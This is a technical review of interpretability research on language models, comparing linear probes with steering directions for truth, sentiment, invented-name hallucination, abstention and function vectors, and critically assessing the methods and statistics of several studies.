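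The mean difference is better than the detector for steering. A push of length 1 along the detector, (0.71, −0.71), moves the activation only 0.71 along the concept axis and also shifts it along the second axis, where the classes don't differ. A push of the same length along the mean difference moves the activation by 1 along the concept axis and doesn't change its position on the second.

This comparison assumes that later layers respond to the first axis. If they subtract the heartbeat, as the best detector does, the push along the detector changes their result by 1.41 and the push along the mean difference changes it by 1. The algebra proves that the two directions differ, but not that the mean difference always steers better. Which one steers better depends on how the rest of the model uses the activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

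### Park and colleagues' causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the same two roles at the point where a model chooses its next token. The model has a vector *c* for the text so far and a vector *t* for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's probability is proportional to exp(*c*·*t*). A concept can have one direction among the token vectors and another among the context vectors. Park and colleagues prove that the token direction corresponds to a linear probe and the context direction to a steering vector.

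Park and colleagues connect the probe and the steering vector with what they call a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles. They require concepts that can vary independently to be perpendicular under it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates. An invertible matrix *A* transforms the token vectors, apart from a constant shift, and the inverse of its transpose transforms the context vectors, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the new coordinates, a concept's probe and steering vector point the same way, so in the original coordinates the steering vector is *A*ᵀ*A* times the probe direction.

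This result has the same form as Haufe and colleagues' rule, in which the pattern is a matrix times the filter, but the matrices are different. Park and colleagues' result also concerns the model's output, whereas most probes and steering vectors act on middle layers. It doesn't justify using a probe as a steering vector without converting it first. Park and colleagues support the theory with experiments on LLaMA-2. A critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the perpendicular directions this line of work reports for categories and hierarchies of concepts appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. If so, finding them is weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning.

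### A family of directions for truth and sentiment

Earlier studies mostly compared one trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the two:

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹Δ*μ*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* controls how much the covariance matters. At *λ* = 0, this is the best detector from the algebra above. As *λ* grows, it approaches the mean difference. In the two-channel example, it gives these results:

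| *λ* | Direction | AUROC | Movement of the concept axis for a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | (1, −0.4) | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

With a real model, *λ* = 0 is not usable. The covariance matrix has several thousand rows and columns, and Sadeghi and Becker estimated it from fewer examples than that, so it has no inverse. Adding *λI* makes it invertible and also keeps the direction from fitting noise in the sample. They measured *λ* in units of *τ*, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 1.5 in the example.

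They used three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little less than halfway through. For truth, they took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and paired each question with reference answers labelled true or false. They computed the directions from half the questions and tested them on the other half. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, split the same way.

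A stronger push nearly always has a larger effect, so to compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker used strengths that caused the same small side effect. They measured this side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions after 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. Their steering score for truth was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they cut a review off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how the model's predictions shifted between eight positive and eight negative words.

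For both concepts and all three models, detection was best near *λ* = *τ*, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best with *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*, much closer to the mean difference.

The next table shows that it is less clear how much a user would lose by steering with the detector. It gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect, first for the direction at *λ* = *τ* and then for an intermediate direction that Sadeghi and Becker chose on one half of the test data and measured on the other. The columns for matched texts come from a control experiment.

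| Concept and model | *λ* = *τ*, original texts | *λ* = *τ*, matched texts | Intermediate, original texts | Intermediate, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truth, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truth, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

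With the original texts, the results for truth fit the algebra well. Steering with a good truth detector had between a fifth and two thirds of the effect of steering with the mean difference, and no other direction clearly beat the mean difference. Sentiment looked like an exception, because its detectors steered nearly as well as the mean difference and the intermediate directions steered 27–56% better than the mean difference.

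But the sentiment experiment had computed its directions at the end of a 120-word extract and steered on different text, after 24 words and an added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, most of the exception disappeared. The effect of steering with the detecting directions fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect, and an intermediate direction still gave a clear gain only in Qwen. A mean difference is the right pattern only for the kind of text and position it was computed from.

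The truth result is not completely stable either. In the matched version for Gemma, the direction at *λ* = *τ* steered 30% better than the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect when Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt. Even in this version, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

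That ordering is their most robust finding. They repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, and it held in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truth at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering barely worked. Their rule for counting a success allows the two best ranges to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they were entirely separate. The 60 combinations are not independent, because they come from only three models and two data sets, and the repeated runs compared only six directions each. The ordering also held when they steered by rotating the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it, in the four cases where that method could reach the chosen side effect.

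Sadeghi and Becker also tested the algebra's assumption that later layers respond only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. If so, a direction's steering effect should be proportional to the cosine of its angle with the mean difference, after adjusting for how strong a push the side-effect limit permits. This correctly predicted where steering would peak in all six cases. The detectors had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, lower than the 0.71 of the two-channel example, and the limit permitted pushes along them that were only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. But the prediction was too low for Gemma throughout (0.33 against a measured 0.64 for truth at *λ* = *τ*) and for some sentiment directions, so later layers must also respond to something besides the mean difference.

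Detection can also work well at a layer where steering has little effect. At layer 10 of LLaMA, adding the mean difference raised the true answer's log-likelihood by 0.455 relative to the strongest false one. At layer 28, adding the mean difference at that layer's own side-effect limit raised it by only 0.011, although a detector there still had an AUROC of 0.937. Sentiment steering in LLaMA, however, remained strong in the late layers.

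At the main layer, the gain for truth was between 0.33 and 0.60, which multiplies the odds of the true answer against the strongest false one by roughly 1.4 to 1.8. This control is real but modest. Sadeghi and Becker did not measure how often the model's preferred answer changed. They compared the truth and sentiment directions with the mean difference, but used random directions as a baseline only in a separate experiment on abstention, covered in the next section. The same baseline here would have settled whether the effect is specific. It probably is, because there is no particular reason for a random push to favour true answers over false ones.

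### Moving the directions to another model

If two models represent truth in similar ways, a direction from one might work in the other. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between them on 12,800 neutral texts.

Filters and patterns also transfer between models differently. A steering vector is a change in the activations, so a map from model A to model B can be applied to it directly. A probe is a set of weights applied to A's activations, so using it in B requires first mapping B's activations back into A's space. This is equivalent to multiplying the probe's weights by the transpose of the reverse map.

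The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. The paper concludes that how a concept is read is more consistent across models than how it is changed.

The evidence for this is weak. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the categories Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The comparisons also come from only three models, so one odd model affects many of them. A percentage of AUROC and a percentage of steering effect are not on the same scale. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured detection by the distance between the classes, the probes did better in nine comparisons, not 11. The maps also fitted the truth and sentiment texts much less well than neutral ones. If a poor map damages a steering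 vector more than a probe, as it may, the difference would be little evidence about the models.

### A truth probe taken apart

The covariance is one reason a probe can mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Another is that the probe may rely on features the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* split a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B into SAE features and found that ablating the features the probe shared with the model flipped far more answers than ablating those that mattered only to the probe.

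The experiment gave the model simple factual statements, such as claims about cities or chemical symbols, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False," to each. The probe direction came from a regression of the activations on two labels, whether the statement was true and whether it contained a negation. This direction describes how activations change with truth, so in Haufe and colleagues' terms it is already a pattern. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

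The experimenters ranked the SAE features twice. The first ranking used only the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe. The second used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in a feature's activity would shift the model between "True" and "False". The two lists shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, which is far more than chance would give but still only about one in nine of the top 200.

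Alignment is a poor guide because a feature can point exactly along the probe direction and still contribute almost nothing if it is barely active on these statements. The experimenters also chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Ablating those flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 12.1% for 16 shared features and 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned ones. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%. So this probe direction does affect behaviour, and the probe can help to find the features responsible. The failure found in the experiment is narrower than the title suggests.

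The headline gap (up to 27% against 6%) also shrinks on new data. When the experimenters ranked features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, ablating the shared set flipped 12.2% of statements and ablating the probe-only set flipped 8.5%. The effect varied by subject, from 24% of statements about Spanish–English translations to none about classes of animals.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. In a run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Removing the features did not stop the model from lying, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

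The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements and "False" to only 90. 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones changed. In total, 90 answers changed, with a net loss of 58 correct answers, so about 74 changes made a right answer wrong and 16 made a wrong answer right. About four in five of the changes were therefore to correct "True" answers, although most of the model's "True" answers were wrong.

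We would expect this result if the ablated features provided evidence that a statement is true. A general bias towards the word "False" should have affected false statements at least as often. But the model had been told to lie, so it may already have been close to answering "False" on true statements, and a small general bias would then change its answers mainly on those. Reporting the size of the shift separately for true and false statements would help distinguish the two explanations.

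### Was the Pythia test fair?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a much larger gap between reading and control. Xun studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved at many stages of training. The experiments covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and used four families of tasks.

Probes could detect the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage onwards, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size. The models' own answers at step 1,000 contained little of this information, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.65 for the four sizes Xun lists. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, the effect of adding the probe direction was indistinguishable from that of adding random directions of equal length. In four of the other five, it made the answers worse. Xun concludes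 that representations become readable long before they can be used to control behaviour.

The near-perfect reading at step 1,000 is suspicious because the smallest model, after less than 1% of its training, did as well as the largest at the end. One explanation is that the label was already in the input. Xun describes the tasks as "controlled answer-format contrasts", and if the two classes used different wording, any network that keeps track of its input tokens would let a probe tell them apart. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't print its prompts. It also gives no score for an untrained network or for a probe on the input words alone. In the Othello study, that kind of baseline showed how much of the probe's success came from training.

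The steering test is also hard to interpret. Xun pushed activations along the weights of a trained probe, and those weights are a filter. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that using a filter would weaken steering considerably but not eliminate it, since even their worst truth detector had about a fifth of the mean difference's effect. The size of the push may matter more. Xun's main measurements used a vector of length 1 in every model, whereas Sadeghi and Becker scaled theirs to the length of the activation. At the layers they studied, activations had a length of about 10 in LLaMA and about 40,000 in Gemma, so a push of length 1 would be substantial in LLaMA but negligible in Gemma.

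Xun responds to this objection by saying that stronger pushes also had no effect, but the paper doesn't list their strengths. The largest average effect of a unit push in the study was 0.016 in the model's answer score. For the two largest models, that is less than the typical effect of a random push. The paper also doesn't show that any direction, such as the mean difference, could steer the models on these tasks. The four harmful results deserve little weight, because about two of the 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance.

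The variation in activations along the probe direction grows during training, by a factor of 57 in the largest model, while the steering effect stays below 0.11% of that variation. From this, Xun infers that steering fails because the later layers increasingly ignore the variable. But the 0.11% figure comes from dividing a change in the answer score by a distance in activation space. These have different units, so the ratio isn't a meaningful percentage. It would also fall as the variation grew, even if each push had the same effect.

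Still, pushes of this kind along these probes did nearly nothing, which supports Xun's warning against inferring control from a probe's accuracy. It doesn't support the paper's other conclusion, that probes are already dependable sensors from step 1,000, because a probe that detects the wording of a prompt would produce the same scores.

### What truth probes track

Researchers have doubted for several years that "truth" is the right name for what these probes detect. Negation is a simple way to test this. On affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", a probe can succeed by detecting whether the words usually go together. "Paris is not in France" contains the same familiar pair of words but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated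 ones.

Methods that look for truth without labels raise another doubt. The best known, contrast-consistent search, presents each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a probe whose two probabilities add up to 1, with one of them close to 1. A direction for truth would meet these conditions, since exactly one of the answers is right. But a probe could also meet them by using any property that a question may or may not have, such as ending in the word "banana". It could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent, regardless of which answer is right.

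Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved this in general in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also showed it in practice. When they added irrelevant words to texts at random, the method could find the added word instead of the answer. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, truth is one of many members of the equivalence class that the conditions define.

The probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* comes from later work that deals with negation directly. Half of its twelve sets of statements are negated versions of the other half. The probe's overall AUROC of 0.98 rules out the simplest rival explanation, that it detects familiar word pairs, because such a detector would rank the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones backwards.

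The experiment leaves another in place. The model had to answer every statement incorrectly, so whenever a statement was true, the required answer was "False". A probe for truth and a probe for the required answer would therefore give the same readings, apart from the sign. Varying both the negation and the instruction would separate all three meanings:

| Statement and instruction | Reading if the probe tracks truth | If it tracks familiar word pairs | If it tracks "the required answer is False" |
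|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", answer wrongly | high | high | high |
| "Paris is in France", answer correctly | high | high | low |
| "Paris is not in Japan", answer correctly | high | low | low |
| "Paris is not in France", answer correctly | low | high | high |

The ablation gives some evidence against the interpretation that the features represent the required answer. If the features had made the model answer "False" to true statements, removing them should have produced more "True" answers to those statements, but it mostly produced fewer. Unusually, this intervention helps determine what the features represent, because the two interpretations predict opposite changes.

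A separate difficulty is that a truth direction may change with the model's instructions. Long and colleagues (2025), whose experimental setting the paper borrowed, found that truth-related representations change when a model is told to deceive. A direction fitted to honest answers may then misclassify dishonest ones, which is a serious problem for the deception monitors discussed later. The paper also cites Sahoo and colleagues (2026), who found that accurate probes depended on the format of a task.

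A probe could separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA without detecting truth. The false answers often repeat popular misconceptions, so a probe that tracked what most people say would do badly. But correcting a misconception tends to call for caution or denial, so the true answers may share a style that a probe could learn instead. Sadeghi and Becker kept all the answers to a question in the same half of the data, which prevents the probe from memorising answers, but they computed and tested their truth directions on this one data set. They acknowledge that truth probes can generalise poorly to other data sets.

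Truth in these models is therefore readable within the data sets tested and, at some layers, modestly controllable. It is only partly identified, because the evidence against different rival explanations often comes from different models and data sets. Researchers have done even less to rule out rival explanations for sentiment. The steering score counts words such as "great" and "terrible", so a direction for praise in general would pass the test as easily as one for the reviewer's opinion. Testing on reviews that quote someone else's praise to disagree with it would distinguish the two.

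## Invented names: a model that registers a fake and answers anyway

If someone asks for the capital of Norlandia, which does not exist, a language model may reply that it knows of no such place, or it may name a city, which would be a hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis in fact). *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model can separate invented names from real ones without error and still make up answers about most of the invented ones. It concludes that detecting a fake and acting on it are independent abilities. That would be a wider gap between detection and control than the one for truth, where good detectors steered weakly but in the right direction.

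### A perfect detector and a push the wrong way

This preprint mainly concerns the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 26 layers and activations of 2,304 numbers. The basic question set has 50 questions about obviously invented names and 50 about real ones. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt each scored one question after training on the other 99. They reached an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. A single attention head did equally well. One SAE feature in layer 22 was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones.

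Part of this success doesn't depend on the model's layers, because the length of the stored vector that the model looks up for each token before the first layer was enough to classify 83% of the names correctly. The probe may be responding to rare spellings. Galeone and colleagues reply that the attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are also rare in text, so this result suggests that the head tracks how familiar a name is. It doesn't show whether anything in the model represents that Norlandia does not exist. Galeone and colleagues give no detection score for the subtler fakes they used later, such as "the Treaty of Valmora".

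They then tried to make the model refuse, which here means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The mean difference between invented and real names also separated them with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. Amplifying the SAE feature up to 50 times left refusals unchanged and reduced the number of correct answers about real names by two. Switching off the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated invented from real names had no effect.

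Directions taken from the model's output vocabulary worked better. Each token has a row in the model's output matrix, and adding that row to the activation raises the token's score. Galeone and colleagues averaged the rows for one list of words and subtracted the average for another. They built two directions this way:

| Direction | Words it makes more likely | Words it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
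| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The detecting direction separates invented from real names almost perfectly, although its makers chose its words by hand. Its cosine with the refusing direction is 0.12, an angle of about 83°. A cosine of 1 would mean the two directions coincide, while the cosine between unrelated directions in a space this large typically differs from 0 by about 0.02. The mean difference has a cosine of −0.06 with the refusing direction. Galeone and colleagues treat these low values as their central result.

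### Where the 0.12 comes from

The word lists alone could produce a cosine of this size. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while "It" goes up in one and down in the other. Suppose that all the rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The detecting direction then has ten components of ±1/5 and a length of √0.4, and the refusing direction has eight components of ±1/4 and a length of √0.5. The three shared words contribute 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20, so the cosine is

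0.05 / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11.

Real rows are neither perpendicular nor equally long, so the close match with 0.12 may be partly luck. Still, the figure depends heavily on the choice of words. Under the same assumptions, replacing "It" in the refusing list with an unrelated word would double the cosine to 0.22.

This also weakens the evidence that the gap is general. Galeone and colleagues found a cosine between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, but they used the same lists for every model, so the same overlap was present each time. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was almost identical before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200). They infer that the geometry comes from pretraining, but the match mostly shows that tuning hardly changed the output matrix.

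The refusing direction is a poor test of control for a related reason. It consists of words that open a refusal, and the steering experiments added directions in the model's last six layers (20–25). Adding this direction so late is close to directly raising the score of "cannot", which would alter replies even if the model had no internal state for refusing. Galeone and colleagues equate it with the direction that other researchers found for refusals of harmful requests, but those researchers derived theirs from activations.

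The same shortcut explains the study's success with JSON, a common data format. When Gemma produces JSON, it wraps the text in marks that set off computer code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the row for those marks from the row for an opening brace. The resulting direction both distinguished wrapped from unwrapped output and, when added, removed the marks from every reply to a set of simple sums. None of 100 random directions removed them from every reply. But this behaviour is a choice between two tokens, and the direction is the difference between their rows. Whether a model invents a capital for Norlandia does not depend on a single pair of tokens.

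### Why the cosine cannot predict steering

Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a high cosine between detector and control means a behaviour is easy to steer. The JSON marks are easy to remove, yet the detector they built for them from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed them, as it was for invented names. The cosine of 1 for format had come from comparing a vector with itself.

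There is also no single detector to compare with. The mean difference and the word-list direction both detect invented names almost perfectly, but the cosine between them is only 0.11. Galeone and colleagues describe detection as an equivalence class of directions, so the cosine depends on which direction a researcher picks. Models with similar cosines also behave very differently. Llama 3.2 1B refused all the invented names, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40%, and Gemma 2 2B made up answers about 70% of the time.

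They suggest testing instead whether the direction that steers a behaviour also detects it. The format direction detected format with an AUROC of about 1, while the refusing direction detected invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is more sensible, though it covers two behaviours and uses the same hand-picked words.

A more basic objection is that a layer can read from one direction and write to another. A neuron could respond to activity along the detecting direction by adding a vector along the refusing direction, even if the two directions were exactly perpendicular. A low cosine therefore cannot show that a signal has no effect on a model's output, or that steering will fail. Yet Galeone and colleagues argue that Llama's refusals cannot pass through the detecting direction because the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Their claim that detecting and acting are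 separate faculties depends on this argument.

### Unused, or badly pushed?

The most direct evidence that Gemma doesn't use the signal is an ablation. Galeone and colleagues removed the component along the detecting direction at layer 25, and the model still predicted "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with nearly the same probability. But layer 25 is the last layer, so the ablation could not undo any use of the signal in earlier layers. The prediction is also ambiguous, because "Nor" could begin either an invented answer or "Norlandia is a fictional country".

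Gemma's unsteered behaviour suggests the opposite. On a harder set of 115 questions, it refused 12 of the 30 about obviously fake names, 4 of the 30 about subtly fake ones, and none of the 55 about real ones. Some information that distinguishes these groups must therefore have reached its output.

The detecting direction was not a complete failure at steering either. Adding it on 100 fakes lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, without a single false refusal on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues then rotated it 15° towards the refusing direction:

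*d*(15°) = cos 15° · *d*(detecting) + sin 15° · *r*,

where *r* is the part of the refusing direction perpendicular to the detecting one. On the harder set, this raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obvious fakes and from 13% to 60% for subtle ones. It caused one false refusal among the 55 real questions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. A push two thirds as strong caused none, but raised refusals of subtle fakes only to 33%.

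The improvement is large, but the rotation may have contributed little to it. The improvement is measured against no steering, and the rotated vector still has a cosine of 0.97 with the unrotated one. In the only side-by-side test, the model refused 12 of 20 invented names without steering, 17 with the detecting direction, 18 with the rotated one and 16 with *r* alone. Differences of one name are too small to rank these directions. The paper reports random pushes only for format, so it is unclear how much of the effect on invented names is specific to the directions chosen.

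The experiments therefore show that several directions worked poorly for steering in the places tested, but the model may still use what it registers.

The mean difference is the most puzzling failure, since it was usually the better steering direction for truth and sentiment. It probably fails here because the activations at the last token of a prompt also contain information about the coming reply. Gemma makes up answers about most invented names, so the average activation for those names largely reflects a model about to make something up. Adding "invented minus real" would push the model further towards doing so. Consistent with this, activations at layer 25 pointed less towards the refusing direction for invented names than for real ones.

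### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that does change refusals. Galeone and colleagues do not discuss this work, although it used the same model family and size.

Ferrando and colleagues collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for SAE features that were active far more often for one group than for the other in all four categories. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and scores levelled off around layer 9.

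The feature that picks out unknown names in the database also responds to invented names such as "Michael Joordan", which suggests that it represents unfamiliarity. It does not detect non-existence, because the unknown names in the database belong to real people and things.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat model, the model refused nearly 100% of questions about unknown names. They compared this with steering ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength. When they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. This second result is stronger evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because the vectors added in steering were about twice as long as the activation.

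Steering this strongly can have erratic effects. In one example, when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model made up an answer, Berlin. At a steering strength of 200, the model declined to answer, but at 500, within the range used in the main test, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player.

Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention significantly more than strengthening nine of ten random features did. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the top feature outperformed only one of ten random features. Steering also changed refusals less in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model.

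This could explain why amplifying the SAE feature in the later study had no effect, since that feature is in layer 22, after both heads. One result fits this explanation less well. When Galeone and colleagues switched off all attention in layers 17–25, the model still answered 95% of a small set of real questions correctly, so these heads cannot be the only route by which well-known facts reach the output.

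The unknown-name feature might instead track how hard a token was to predict. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the two. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of the titles and the known-name feature for 6%. This supports the label, although the feature missed nearly half of the songs the model should not have known.

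In 2025, Anthropic described a related circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. Anthropic's researchers suggested that many hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model lacks the facts. On this account, a model needs no signal for "fake" to refuse a question about Norlandia, because the name's unfamiliarity is enough. A researcher who amplifies a detector of fakes may therefore be amplifying a signal that the circuit does not use. The details seem to vary between models, since in Gemma 2 2B the unknown-name feature has the larger effect and the known-name feature lowers refusals only slightly.

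### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A model can also recognise a name and be unsure of the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act on such uncertainty. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its choice. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. In GPT-4o, the first-round probability was the best predictor of abstention, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or topic.

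To test for a causal role, they steered Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They then steered the model in both directions along this difference on 500 other questions, using vectors at most 6% as long as the activation. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at one extreme of steering and 7.0% at the other.

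This is strong evidence of control. The pushes were small enough that general disruption is an unlikely cause, although the main text reports no comparison with random vectors. The evidence that the vector represents confidence is weaker. Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it could equally represent the decision to answer.

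The statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift by the same gap. The model picks its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the gap is negative, which makes the supposed cause almost the same thing as the outcome. A vector built from the first round, before abstaining was an option, would be a cleaner test.

This confidence also seems only weakly related to whether the model is right. At the point where the researchers steered, probes predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model may act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor predictor of correctness.

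Sadeghi and Becker asked which wrong answers this kind of steering can stop. They gave their three models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed them to answer "I don't know". For each question they recorded the model's default answer and five randomly sampled answers. Among questions where none of the six answers was correct, they called an error uncertain if the wrong default answer came up in at most two of the samples and confident if it came up in at least four.

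Their "unknown" direction was the mean difference between questions with no correct answer among the six and questions with at least one. The table gives the change in abstention, in percentage points, after steering along this direction. The last column gives the change after a push in a random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random push |
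|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The direction clearly affects abstention more than a random push does, so it controls abstention. Its stronger effect on uncertain errors is less specific to the direction, because strong random pushes also affected uncertain answers more than confident ones. Steering mostly changed whether the models answered, and it rarely turned an error into a correct answer, even when one of the model's samples had been right.

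Steering with the detector worked almost as well as steering with the mean difference in two of the three models. On uncertain errors, the detector raised abstention by 28 points in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 30 and 18 for the mean difference. It was clearly weaker only in LLaMA (32 points against 44). So a detector that reads this concept can also work well for controlling it.

However, the evidence doesn't fully support the name "unknown" for this direction. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group, so the direction mostly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly. As in the study of confidence, the direction may represent the model's upcoming decision about whether to answer more than a lack of knowledge.

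### What would reconcile the results

These findings fit together if a model has a signal for unfamiliar names that is often too weak to stop it from answering. The signal would act in the middle layers, weakening the retrieval of facts and making refusal more likely. By the end of the prompt, the activations also reflect the coming reply, so a mean difference taken there steers towards whatever the model usually does with that group of questions. The model abstains on most of the PopQA questions without a correct answer, so the direction from those questions raises abstention, whereas Gemma 2 2B usually makes something up about invented names, so the direction from those lowers abstention.

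On this reading, the unfamiliarity of a name is readable in Gemma 2 2B and controllable through the feature that Ferrando and colleagues found. It is also partly identified, because the evidence favours the view that the feature represents unfamiliarity rather than non-existence or how hard a token was to predict.

A researcher could test this explanation on the Norlandia questions by splitting the invented names into those Gemma refuses to answer about and those it makes something up about, then comparing each group with the real names. If the explanation is right, the mean-difference direction from the refused group should raise refusals, and the direction from the made-up group should lower them. If both lower refusals, the reply Gemma is about to give does not explain why the original direction fails.

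The researcher could also remove the unknown-name feature while the model answers the same questions. If the 12 refusals of obvious fakes disappear, the model was using that feature to refuse. If they remain, something else produces them, which strengthens the case for separate faculties. It would also help to ask for Norlandia's capital repeatedly. If Gemma gives the same answer every time, the PopQA results suggest that a gentle push towards "unknown" will seldom stop it.

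## Vectors that make a model perform a task although the answer cannot be read from it

In the studies of truth and invented names, researchers could read a property well but often struggled to use it to change behaviour. Function vectors seem to show the reverse. Adding a function vector to a model's activations makes the model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. A 2026 study reports that such vectors produce correct answers even where the answer can't be read from the activations. How surprising this is depends on what the reading method was looking for.

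### How function vectors work

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", it will probably continue with "dry". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that carries information about the task from the examples to the last token, where the answer begins. They focused on attention heads because these move information between tokens.

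They first ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. In these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured how much the right answer gained:

effect of head *j* = P(right answer, with head *j* set to its average) − P(right answer).

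They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, they kept ten of the 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

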